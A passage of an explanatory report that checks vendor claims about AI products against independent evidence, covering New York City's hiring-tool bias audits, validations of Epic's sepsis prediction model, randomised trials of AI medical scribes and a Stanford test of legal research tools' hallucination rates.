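If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, the selection rates are 50% and 42%, and the impact ratio for women is 0.42 ÷ 0.50, or 0.84. That is just above the 0.8 threshold in the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that US agencies use in discrimination cases. A ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact, meaning that a practice may disadvantage a group, whether or not anyone intended it.

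The auditor repeats the calculation for seven racial and ethnic categories and for each combination of those categories with sex, giving up to 23 ratios per tool. The auditor may leave out any category that represents less than 2% of the data, but must explain why and still report that category's numbers.

Many tools score each applicant and leave the employer to choose the cutoff. For these tools, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. DCWP calls this share the scoring rate, and the impact ratio compares scoring rates in the same way.

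Auditors can use the median without knowing any employer's cut-off, but few employers interview half of their applicants. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, which gives an impact ratio of 1.00. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, the rates are 15% for men and 5% for women, and the ratio is 0.33. The published audit would still show 1.00. This is the same problem as quoting the X-ray software's accuracy at a threshold the clinic does not use.

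The auditor normally has to use historical data, meaning records of the tool's use on real applicants, which may come from several employers. If there is too little such data for a "statistically significant" audit, a phrase DCWP has chosen not to define, the auditor may use test data instead. Test data can be any other data, as long as the summary explains where it came from. The auditor may not guess applicants' sex or race from their names.

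The employer then posts a summary on its website with the audit date, the source of the data, the date it began using the tool, and the number of people, rates and ratios for each category. It must also tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The notice must explain how to ask for a different selection process, but the employer does not have to offer one.

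An employer that breaks the law faces a penalty of up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Every day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day. They note that a discrimination case can cost an employer much more. Since a published audit could help someone bring such a case, an employer with a bad result may prefer to risk the fine.

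### An audit with no pass mark

Local Law 144 requires employers to publish their impact ratios but sets no standard for them. The City of New York states in its guidance that the law requires no particular action in response to an audit's results. If a tool selects women at half the rate of men, the employer complies by publishing the impact ratio of 0.50. Other laws against discrimination still apply, but a different agency, the city's Commission on Human Rights, enforces the city's anti-discrimination law.

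DCWP's rules include an example in which an imaginary employer scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". Only 3 of the 12 Asian women score above the median, compared with three-quarters of applicants in the highest-scoring groups, so their impact ratio is 0.33. White applicants as a whole have a ratio of 0.58. DCWP uses the example to show how to do the calculations and does not comment on the results. Illinois, by contrast, has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions under its Human Rights Act since January 2026 (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026).

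The audit also does not measure whether the tool picks good employees, which is presumably the main reason employers buy one. To test that, an auditor would have to compare the scores of the people an employer hired with their later performance. Ideally, the employer would also hire some people the tool scored low, to see how they perform. Local Law 144 does not require any of this. A program that picked applicants at random would do very well in a bias audit, because with enough applicants all its impact ratios would be close to 1.

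An auditor can meet all of the law's requirements without testing the vendor's main claim. The audit also tests the fairness claim only partially, because a tool could select men and women at equal rates while choosing the best-qualified men and picking women at random. The required categories also leave out age and disability, although employers have long discriminated on both grounds.

### What 116 audits contained

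The fullest study of the published audits is *Auditing the Audits* by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025). Two of its six authors work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which has criticised hiring algorithms, but the team released its data and code, so others can check the counts.

DCWP keeps no central collection of audits, so the researchers searched the websites of employers, vendors and auditors, spending hundreds of hours over about 18 months. Some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, and one report disappeared before the team could save a copy. By early November 2024 they had 44 reports. A single report can cover several tools or jobs, and the 44 reports contained 116 audits by 11 auditors of tools from 22 vendors.

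The team found posted audits from about 2% of the 500 largest American companies. An industry survey found that more than 98% of those companies use software to manage job applications. Much of that software may not count as an automated employment decision tool, so the gap does not show that nearly all of them were breaking the law.

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. One low ratio can be weak evidence of discrimination, because an audit can contain 23 ratios, some of them for very small groups. In DCWP's other worked example, a résumé screener with more than 2,500 applicants, the lowest ratio is 0.789, for Native American women. The tool selected 7 of the 17 in that group. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90.

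All of the low ratios came from comparing groups by race, or by race and sex together, rather than by sex alone. When the researchers counted each breakdown by sex, race or both as a separate set of results, 23% of the sets included a ratio below 0.8. In 41% of those cases, a non-White group had a rate less than four-fifths that of a White group. The rest showed no clear pattern in which groups did better or worse. These results justify a closer look at particular tools, but they don't show that hiring software generally favours White applicants or that it is generally free of bias.

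The calculations were often irregular. Each group is supposed to be compared with the most-selected group, so no ratio should be above 1, but 54% of the audits had at least one that was. Most of these came from one auditor, DCI Consulting Group, which described a method of combining data that sometimes made another group the comparator. Using a comparator with a lower selection rate raises every ratio. For example, if three groups have selection rates of 60%, 50% and 42%, the third group's ratio is 0.70 against the first group and 0.84 against the second.

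### Whose data, and which tool

About 75% of the reports used historical data and 16% used test data. The researchers could not tell which kind the remaining 9% used.

Some of the test data had little to do with the tool. The researchers found fake applicants whose scores came from a random-number function in Python. Random scores tend to give ratios close to 1, but the real tool's ratios might be quite different. In another case, every group in the test data had exactly the same selection rate. The rules require the auditor to describe how the test data was produced, but they do not require the data to resemble real applicants.

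Historical data has a different weakness, because an employer may rely on records pooled from many companies, as long as it contributes its own or has never used the tool. These companies may hire for different jobs and use different cut-offs. Suppose a small firm supplies 1% of the pool, and its use of the tool gives women a ratio of 0.6. The pooled ratio could easily be 0.95, and the firm would post that figure on its website.

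Gerchick and colleagues usually could not tell how much of the data in an audit came from the employer that posted it. They also found "silent duplicates", identical results that appear in more than one place without explanation. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted audits of tools from the hiring-software company HireVue, and these audits appeared to share some underlying analyses. This may be legal, since the rules allow pooling data, but a job seeker who reads Pfizer's audit would reasonably expect it to describe Pfizer's hiring.

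Basic facts about the product were often missing too. In 86% of the audits, the researchers could not find the date when the employer began using the tool, although the law requires that date. In 62%, they could not find the type of job. Without a version number, they could not tell whether a change between the 2023 and 2024 audits came from the software or from the applicants. They found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. The other employers may have stopped using the tools or skipped the annual audit.

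### The applicants nobody can classify

Many applicants do not state their sex or race. The auditor must report how many but leaves them out of the ratios, which can change the result considerably.

Suppose the tool in the earlier example, which selected 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, also assessed 50 people of unknown sex and selected 5 of them.

| Who the 50 people are | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
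| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unknown, so left out | 50 of 100 | 42 of 100 | 0.84 for women |
| 25 men (3 selected) and 25 women (2 selected) | 53 of 125 | 44 of 125 | 0.83 for women |
| All women | 50 of 100 | 47 of 150 | 0.63 for women |
| All men | 55 of 150 | 42 of 100 | 0.87 for men |

The audit would report a ratio of 0.84 regardless of how many of the missing people are men or women. If they divide evenly, that figure is about right. If they are all women, the actual ratio is about 0.63, well below the four-fifths line. If they are all men, men are the less-selected group.

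In 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. To see how much this could matter, the researchers calculated two impact ratios for each group, assuming that all the missing applicants belonged to it and holding the other groups' selection rates constant. One calculation assumed that the tool had selected none of the missing applicants, and the other that it had selected all of them. For the women in the example, this gives a range from 0.56 to 1.23.

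By this method, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that the assumption is unlikely to hold in practice. It affects small groups most, since adding 500 unknown applicants to a group of 10 can produce almost any ratio. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share fell to 28%, which is still high for documents meant to report on bias. Both percentages measure how often the published figures are too incomplete to rule out adverse impact, not how many tools have it.

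Part of the problem would be easy to fix, because an employer knows how many of the people who left the question blank its tool selected. The law does not require the employer to publish that number, but Gerchick and colleagues recommend that audits include it. In the example, reporting that the tool selected 5 of the 50 would replace the range from 0.56 to 1.23 with a single worst case of 0.63, which assumes that all 50 were women.

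### From a ratio to a slogan

Some vendors and auditors drew much stronger conclusions from these audits than the data supported. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". The researchers could not find a statement in the public version of how many applicants were in each group or how many were missing. Another audit used only test data and displayed the results on a dashboard where every light was green. One auditor said that tools had "passed" even where demographic information was missing for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool on anything.

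The claim that a product is free of bias resembles the claim of "zero gender or racial bias" that the FTC challenged in the IntelliVision case. A Local Law 144 audit would be weak substantiation for such a claim. At best, the audit shows that, in one set of records, the selection rates of particular groups differed by no more than a certain amount.

### Why an employer's silence is hard to read

About five months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents, as a job seeker would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%).

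The researchers explain why the missing audits do not show that some 95% of employers were breaking the law. An employer without an audit on its website may not use a hiring tool at all, or may give the tool's score too little weight for the law to apply. It may have posted the audit somewhere the students did not find, or sent its notices by email. It may also never have heard of the law, or have seen a bad result and decided to keep it private. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". The term means that the public cannot tell these cases apart, and it is not an accusation against the employer.

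Null compliance also affects how to interpret the published audits. Gerchick and colleagues report that 96% of the 386 ratios from the students' search were above 0.8. This is consistent with their own finding that 53% of audits contained a low ratio, because if 4% of ratios are low, a set of 23 would contain about one on average. But an employer that gets a 0.6 can drop the tool, give the score less weight so that the law no longer applies, or leave the audit unpublished. Wright and colleagues suggest that this freedom may help to explain why the published ratios are so high. If so, the published audits are a favourable sample and do not represent hiring tools in general.

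### How the city checked

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of how DCWP enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective".

DCWP had examined the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt write that these concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and the public posting of results. They write for DCI Consulting Group, the auditor that reported the ratios above 1. DCI sells these audits and benefits when employers worry about enforcement.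 Their account agrees with DLA Piper's on the main figures.

The 17 possible violations are unproven, and some companies may account for more than one. Still, differences of judgement alone can't easily explain a gap between 1 and 17 on the same documents. According to DLA Piper, the Comptroller's staff found that DCWP had not used its formal workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office.

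How DCWP chose the 32 companies may matter more. It took them from lists of companies with published audits, compiled by researchers at Cornell University and the ACLU. So all 32 had at least tried to comply, and the review doesn't cover employers that had published nothing, where null compliance leaves the biggest gap.

DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find violations. Its web page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, invites people to report employers that skipped the audit, the published summary or the notices. Applicants who never receive a notice will seldom know there is anything to report. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's general hotline, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. The hotline told one caller to complain to the employer that was allegedly breaking the law.

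DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources justified relying on complaints. The first point is weak because most of the test complaints never reached it. Timko and Schmidt report that DCWP fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised to handle complaints better, review audits more closely, and make more use of interviews and demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. It also declined to fully investigate the 17 potential violations that the Comptroller had identified, so the number of actual violations among them may never be known.

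The sources disagree about whether DCWP could have done more under the existing law. Wright and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the law gave DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller concluded that the law allows such investigations and that DCWP rarely carried them out. DCWP's commissioner can issue subpoenas, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), and a subpoena could show how much weight an employer gives to a score.

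Sam Levine, who ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau under President Biden, became DCWP commissioner in early 2026, after the period the Comptroller reviewed. The law firm WilmerHale reports that DCWP now has more money and staff and a new division for research and data analysis, and that algorithmic decision-making is among the agency's priorities. It advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. The City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* also requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

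## Do medical AI products perform in hospitals as their vendors report?

Employers seldom learn how rejected applicants would have performed, but hospitals record what happened to every patient, whether or not the software raised an alert. Researchers can therefore count how often the software was right and wrong, both for patients it flagged and for those it didn't. Several teams have done this for the Epic Sepsis Model, and their results varied widely depending on what they counted as a correct prediction.

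Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4% increase in mortality, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026). The paper evaluates a model made by Epic Systems, which supplies record-keeping software to more than half of US hospitals and health systems. Every 15 or 20 minutes, the model uses the patient's electronic record to calculate a score from 0 to 100. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert.

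### The first version at Michigan

Epic released the first version of its sepsis prediction model in 2018, after developing it on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. Epic's information sheet gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, where chance would give 0.5. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published an external validation, which tests a model on people or data from outside the setting where it was developed. They found an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine, the university's health system.

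The researchers counted a score of 6 or more as an alert, a threshold within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8. Their published totals are enough to fill in the whole table.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model detected 843 of 2,552 cases, a sensitivity of 33%. It raised alerts in nearly one in five hospitalisations, and about one in eight alerts was correct.

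Doctors find most sepsis without help, so a hospital also needs to know how many of the patients the model flags would otherwise have been treated late. Of the 843 patients it caught, 183 had not received timely antibiotics. Healthcare Innovation reports that 60% of the 1,709 missed patients did, which leaves about 680 whom neither the doctors nor the model caught early. So the model flagged roughly 21% of the patients who most needed an alert. One in every 38 patients it flagged was in this group.

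Epic also cited the 183 as patients the model would probably have identified and doctors might have missed. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic also objected to the researchers' method. Epic said they had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to flag as many possible cases as it can, and had skipped the tuning a hospital does before using the model. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but the model would have missed more than the 67% of cases it already missed. It also would not have changed the AUC, which covers all thresholds. The objection about tuning is stronger, and Epic later acted on it.

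### What counts as sepsis, and when

Epic's figures differed from 0.63 mainly because Epic and the Michigan team defined sepsis and its onset differently. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained the difference in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, although hospitals and departments differ in what they bill as sepsis. It had also dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and counted only scores from before a patient met those criteria.

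Singh said Epic's own analysis wasn't wrong, because the two sides had defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently. He thought Epic's definition was less useful. A model trained to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognise, at the time they recognise it, may not help with the cases they overlook.

The first version also used antibiotic orders as an input. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics at 2 pm. The order makes the patient's score jump at 2.15, but the doctor learns nothing from the resulting alert. The patient then meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 4 pm. Researchers who count every score up to 4 pm would conclude that the model predicted sepsis nearly two hours early, while those who stop counting at 2 pm would conclude that it missed the case.

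Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much a model's results depend on which of its scores are counted. They used 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine and one clinical definition of sepsis throughout, and varied only the scores they counted.

| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were right |
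| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Epic's sepsis model performs better than the top of the range Epic reported when every score is counted, but no better than chance when the count includes only scores that could have given a doctor new information. This difference affects most sepsis cases, because in 85% of them clinicians had ordered a test or treatment before the patient met the criteria for sepsis.

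The last row is a severe test because Kamran and colleagues treated any of four orders as a sign that a clinician had recognised sepsis, including one for lactate, a blood test that doctors may order on a mild suspicion. When they instead used all scores from before the first antibiotics or fluids, the AUC was 0.55. Early scores also rest on less data, and the AUC of a simple comparison model that ignored clinicians' orders fell too, from 0.60 to 0.51. The AUC of Epic's model fell further, which suggests that the model relied partly on the doctors' own suspicions.

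Epic's claim for its first version was therefore *narrowed*. A study at Prisma Health in South Carolina gives the figure some independent support under a definition like Epic's. It identified sepsis from diagnosis codes and found an AUC of 0.83. But a hospital that read the information sheet as a promise of early warning would have been misled, because the Michigan results contradict that reading.

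The Epic sepsis model had similar problems at other hospitals. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested the first version on 145,885 encounters in two county emergency departments in Houston. The model identified 14.7% of sepsis cases within a six-hour window, and the median warning time was zero minutes. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarises a study of nine hospitals, which found that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once.

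### What Epic changed

Epic overhauled its sepsis model in 2022 (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, Becker's Hospital Review, 2022), addressing much of the criticism. It replaced the billing-code definition of sepsis with Sepsis-3, an international clinical standard that requires a suspected infection and signs of failing organs. It also switched from a regression formula to a large set of decision trees and let each hospital retrain the model on its own past patients. The inputs still include medications given to the patient, so researchers still had to check whether the scores reflected doctors' treatment decisions.

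The fullest test so far is *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), whose first author also led the 2021 study. The researchers followed 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, each of which had retrained the model on local records. Epic staff had told them that the company's own tests at three sites gave AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86. To compare the four systems fairly, the researchers set the threshold at each so that the model detected 60% of cases.

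| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Alerts that were right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The results roughly confirmed Epic's figure. Michigan's was slightly below the range, and two other health systems' were above it. The new version also outperformed the old one at every site and every threshold. The old version's AUCs on the same patients ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. At Michigan in 2021, the old model detected 33% of sepsis cases with a specificity of 83%. The new one detects 60% with the same specificity, although the two studies defined sepsis differently.

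The last row of the table qualifies this. Epic advises hospitals not to rely on scores from a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. This removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If those patients count as missed, the model caught about 42% of cases there rather than 60%.

The new version held up much better when the researchers counted only predictions made before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, with AUCs between 0.80 and 0.90. But the Sepsis-3 definition, as hospitals compute it from their records, counts a patient as infected only if someone ordered both a culture and antibiotics, so patients whose sepsis nobody noticed are not counted as cases. The model was also already in use at all four systems, so its alerts could have prompted the orders used to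 define sepsis, which would make it look more accurate. Wong and colleagues found no rise in sepsis rates after the switch, so this effect was probably small.

### Different AUCs from the same scores

Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem of live alerts by running the new version without showing clinicians its scores. It scored patients in 198,494 encounters at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts. The researchers then graded the same scores against three official definitions of sepsis. The number of sepsis cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, depending on the definition. The AUC was 0.94 under the definition Medicare uses to judge hospitals' quality of care, 0.89 under Sepsis-3, and 0.85 under the CDC's surveillance definition, so a vendor could truthfully report any of the three figures.

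The mix of patients matters at least as much. About two-thirds of these encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and a model can easily give low scores to patients with minor problems such as sprained ankles. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, where doctors face the harder decision, the AUC under Sepsis-3 was 0.75. The patient mix may partly explain the strong results in the four-system study at MetroHealth and Emory, where a typical visit lasted about five hours. Timing also mattered. The AUC under Sepsis-3 did not fall when Dutta and colleagues excluded scores made after the first culture or antibiotic order, but it fell to 0.75 when they excluded those made after the first lactate order.

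Researchers also have to decide whether to grade a model once per patient or on every score it produces. A model that scores patients every 15 minutes produces 288 scores over a three-day stay. Most studies use only the highest, which shows whether the model ever flagged the patient. But a nurse sees each alert as it arrives and needs to know whether that particular alert is meaningful. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports both measures for the new version, without local retraining, across 31,951 hospitalisations at Tufts Medicine near Boston. The AUC was 0.86 when the model was graded by patient, with 6 false alerts for every true one. It was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one, when each score was graded on whether it predicted sepsis in the next eight hours.

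Wong and colleagues got better results when they evaluated individual scores, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 over a 12-hour window. Local retraining and Tuttle and colleagues' hour-by-hour averaging may each explain some of the difference. Even so, clinicians in the four systems would have had to respond to 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within 12 hours.

Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts, for example for eight hours after the first. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated this, the AUC dropped to 0.53, probably because an early false alarm can silence a later, correct one. A hospital would want to test its own silencing rule before relying on it.

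In 2026 an Epic spokesperson told TechTarget that the current model "was independently validated across four health systems". That is a fair description of the AUC, but it leaves out the large differences between hospitals and the false alarms. These problems led Wong and colleagues to advise every hospital to run its own test. The statement also does not apply to every customer. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

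### Whether patients do better

MetroHealth, a public hospital system in Cleveland, randomised emergency patients to care with or without the first version of Epic's alert. Patients in the alert group got antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital. The staff had built a routine around the alert, which went to pharmacists as well as doctors, and this routine may have contributed as much to the result as the score did. Kamran and colleagues cite a study elsewhere in which patients did not get antibiotics any sooner.

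Epic told *Wired* in 2021 that its system had "helped clinicians save thousands of lives", citing a 4% reduction in sepsis deaths in the Prisma study. That study compared patients before and after the hospital switched the alerts on, so other changes in care could have contributed to the reduction. Wong and colleagues did not design their study to measure deaths, and the claim about lives saved cannot be tested with the public evidence.

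### AI scribes and the time they save

Randomised trials are further along for AI scribes, which record a conversation between doctor and patient and draft the clinical note. Vendors market them mainly as a way to save time. Microsoft, for example, reported that clinicians at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago spent 24% less time on average drafting notes with its DAX Copilot, according to Healthcare IT News' *Ambient AI doesn't improve efficiency across the board, study finds*.

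Figures like this are hard to interpret without a comparison group. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes*, a review, describes a study of 3,442 physicians in which those who used a scribe cut their time in notes from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes per visit, a drop of 9%. Colleagues without a scribe went from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes over the same period, so the scribe itself may have saved about 12 seconds per visit.

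A trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), dealt with this by randomly assigning 238 physicians in 14 specialties to one of three groups. For two months from November 2024, one group had DAX, one had its competitor Nabla, and one had no scribe. The main outcome was time spent writing notes, measured from computer logs. The intervals below are 95% confidence intervals, the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data.

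| Product | Change in note-writing time against no scribe | 95% interval | Share of visits in which doctors used it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nabla | −9.5% | −17.2% to −1.8% | 29.5% |
| Microsoft DAX | −1.7% | −9.4% to +5.9% | 33.5% |

Nabla saved time, though the true saving could be anywhere from under 2% to 17%. DAX had no clear effect. The trial compared each product with no scribe rather than with each other, and it covered only two months at one health system, so it provides little basis for ranking them.

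Nabla's press release *NEJM AI Trial Reports Efficiency Gains for Physicians* (2025) claims in its headline that physicians using its assistant became more efficient, and the trial *confirmed* that. Microsoft's claimed 24% saving lies far outside the UCLA interval if it is read as an average for all doctors who receive the software. But UCLA's doctors used DAX in only a third of their visits. If it saved 24% in those visits and nothing in the rest, the average saving would be about 8%, which the interval just includes. So the trial *narrowed* the claim. It may be true of Northwestern, or of visits in which a doctor uses DAX, but a hospital that buys DAX for all its doctors should not expect a 24% saving overall.

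The same arithmetic helps explain why published savings vary so much. Nabla's saving was 9.5% across all visits. If it all came from the visits in which doctors used Nabla, the saving in those visits would be about 32%. That is close to the 28% in *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, which compared emergency visits with and without a scribe, although the doctors were not assigned visits at random. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* found a 69% saving in simulated consultations.

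A second trial, at the University of Wisconsin, randomly assigned 66 clinicians to start using the scribe in one of three waves of 22, and those still waiting served as the comparison group. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) states that the software company provided no funding and that the hospital bought the licences. Documentation time fell by 0.36 hours (about 22 minutes) a day, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. Clinicians also reported less exhaustion. The review *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* gives a drop of 0.44 points (interval 0.25 to 0.62), which appears to come from this trial.

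The largest comparison, which was not randomised, covered 1,809 clinicians who adopted an AI scribe and 6,772 who did not, at institutions using DAX, Abridge or Ambience. The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds* reports that the scribes saved 16 minutes of documentation in an eight-hour day. Total time in the records system fell by 13.4 minutes, with an interval of 9.1 to 17.7. These savings are of the same order as Wisconsin's. Clinicians who used the scribe in more than half of their visits saved the most.

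Doctors seem to like scribes more than the time savings alone would explain. In the UCLA trial, scores on a 10-to-50 scale of burnout and working conditions improved by 2.8 points with DAX and 2.7 with Nabla, although DAX saved no measurable time. The doctors knew whether they had a scribe, which may have influenced their answers, but they may also find it less tiring to correct a draft than to write one. Users of both products reported that the drafts "occasionally" contained clinically significant inaccuracies, and the researchers recorded one mild adverse event.

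## What did outsiders find when they retested legal tools, chatbots and coding assistants?

Legal software that invents a court ruling can mislead a judge. In 2023 a New York lawyer faced sanctions for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. The big legal publishers began launching their own AI research tools that year, and they told lawyers that these tools avoided this problem.

### "100% hallucination-free"

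LexisNexis advertised that its Lexis+ AI "delivers 100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". An executive at its main competitor, Thomson Reuters, which owns the Westlaw database, said the company's method "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero". Magesh, Surani and colleagues collected these statements in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), found that the vendors had offered no clear evidence for them, and tested the products.

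The vendors were confident because their tools used retrieval-augmented generation. The software searches a legal database and passes the documents it finds to a language model, which uses them to write an answer. The answer can still be wrong if the search returns the wrong documents or the model misreads the right ones. Both mistakes are easy to make in law, where a ruling that uses exactly the right words may come from the wrong court or may no longer be valid.

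The researchers, most of them at Stanford University, assembled 202 questions. Eighty were general legal questions, including some from bar exam practice tests. Seventy had answers that depended on the place or date, such as whether a later court had overturned a ruling. Thirty asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a mistaken belief about the law that the tool should correct. The team registered the questions publicly before testing, so it could not later drop questions the tools got right.

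People with legal training graded every answer by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim. They graded an answer as incomplete if the tool refused to respond or gave correct information without citing anything. Another grader, working only from the written instructions, graded 48 answers again and agreed with the original grade 85% of the time.

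| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Average length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 219 words |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 350 words |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% | 175 words |

All three legal tools hallucinated less than GPT-4, the general-purpose model tested for comparison. But Ask Practical Law AI matches Lexis+ AI in the fourth column only because it so rarely gave a full answer. Among complete answers, about 21% of Lexis+ AI's were hallucinations, compared with 44% of Westlaw's and 46% of Ask Practical Law AI's.

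Answer length also complicates the comparison, because a single false statement makes an answer count as wrong and Westlaw's answers contained more statements. If Lexis+ AI had written answers as long as Westlaw's and kept the same error rate per word, roughly a quarter of them would have contained an error. Length might therefore explain about half of the gap between the two, though that may not help a lawyer who has to check every sentence.

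A law firm can't tell from these rates how often the tools would mislead its own staff. A third of the questions were about overturned rulings and regional differences, which the researchers expected AI to struggle with. But hard questions don't fully explain the hallucination rates, because the rates were only slightly lower on general legal research, and the tools did best on questions that contained a false belief.

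### What a "hallucination" was

The researchers asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It named a real case that another judge had decided. Because the citation linked to a real document, it was free of hallucination in LexisNexis's sense. On that reading, a citation passes if the document exists, even if it doesn't answer the question.

The LexisNexis claim may therefore hold only in the narrower sense that the linked documents exist, although Magesh and colleagues mention a report of Lexis+ AI citing cases from a year that had not yet begun. It does not hold if it means that the documents support the answers. Misreading a real case is arguably a worse error for a lawyer than citing a made-up one, because it is harder to discover. Westlaw's tool several times gave the exact opposite of what a court had decided. It also produced the claim that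 the Supreme Court of Nebraska had reversed the US Supreme Court on a matter of federal law, which no state court can do.

Thomson Reuters used the word "hallucination" inconsistently. One executive seemed to mean only invented cases, statutes and regulations, while another defined hallucinations in a press release as "responses that sound plausible but are completely false". Neither matches the researchers' definition, under which one false sentence is enough. A rate of 33% contradicts "nearly zero" if customers take the claim to mean that the answers are true. If the claim covers only invented authorities, the study can't test it because it gives no separate rate for them, though it records Westlaw's tool inventing a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules. Ferguson's reasoning about the undefined word "bias" in the IntelliVision case would also apply here.

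### The product the researchers could not get

Magesh and colleagues first tested Ask Practical Law AI, because Thomson Reuters had refused them access to Westlaw's main AI tool three times. Ask Practical Law AI is available through the Westlaw website, but it searches only practical guides written by the company's own lawyers, not cases and statutes. This largely explains why it left 62% of the questions without a complete answer, and judging Westlaw's main tool by that result would have been unfair.

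Thomson Reuters granted access after the first results came out, and the researchers put the same questions to AI-Assisted Research in late May 2024. It gave accurate answers twice as often as the substitute they had tested first, but also hallucinated twice as often. Testing the substitute had therefore made Thomson Reuters look worse on accuracy and better on hallucination. Without access, the team could not have tested the company's claims about its main product.

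LexisNexis released a second version of Lexis+ AI soon after the researchers finished testing the first in April 2024. The company now promised, more carefully, "not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". When the researchers updated their paper on June 3, their results for LexisNexis already described an old version. All the rates in the table are now more than two years old, too old to guide a firm choosing a legal tool today. The more lasting finding is that access to a trusted database did not by itself make the answers trustworthy.

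### Chatbots on how to vote

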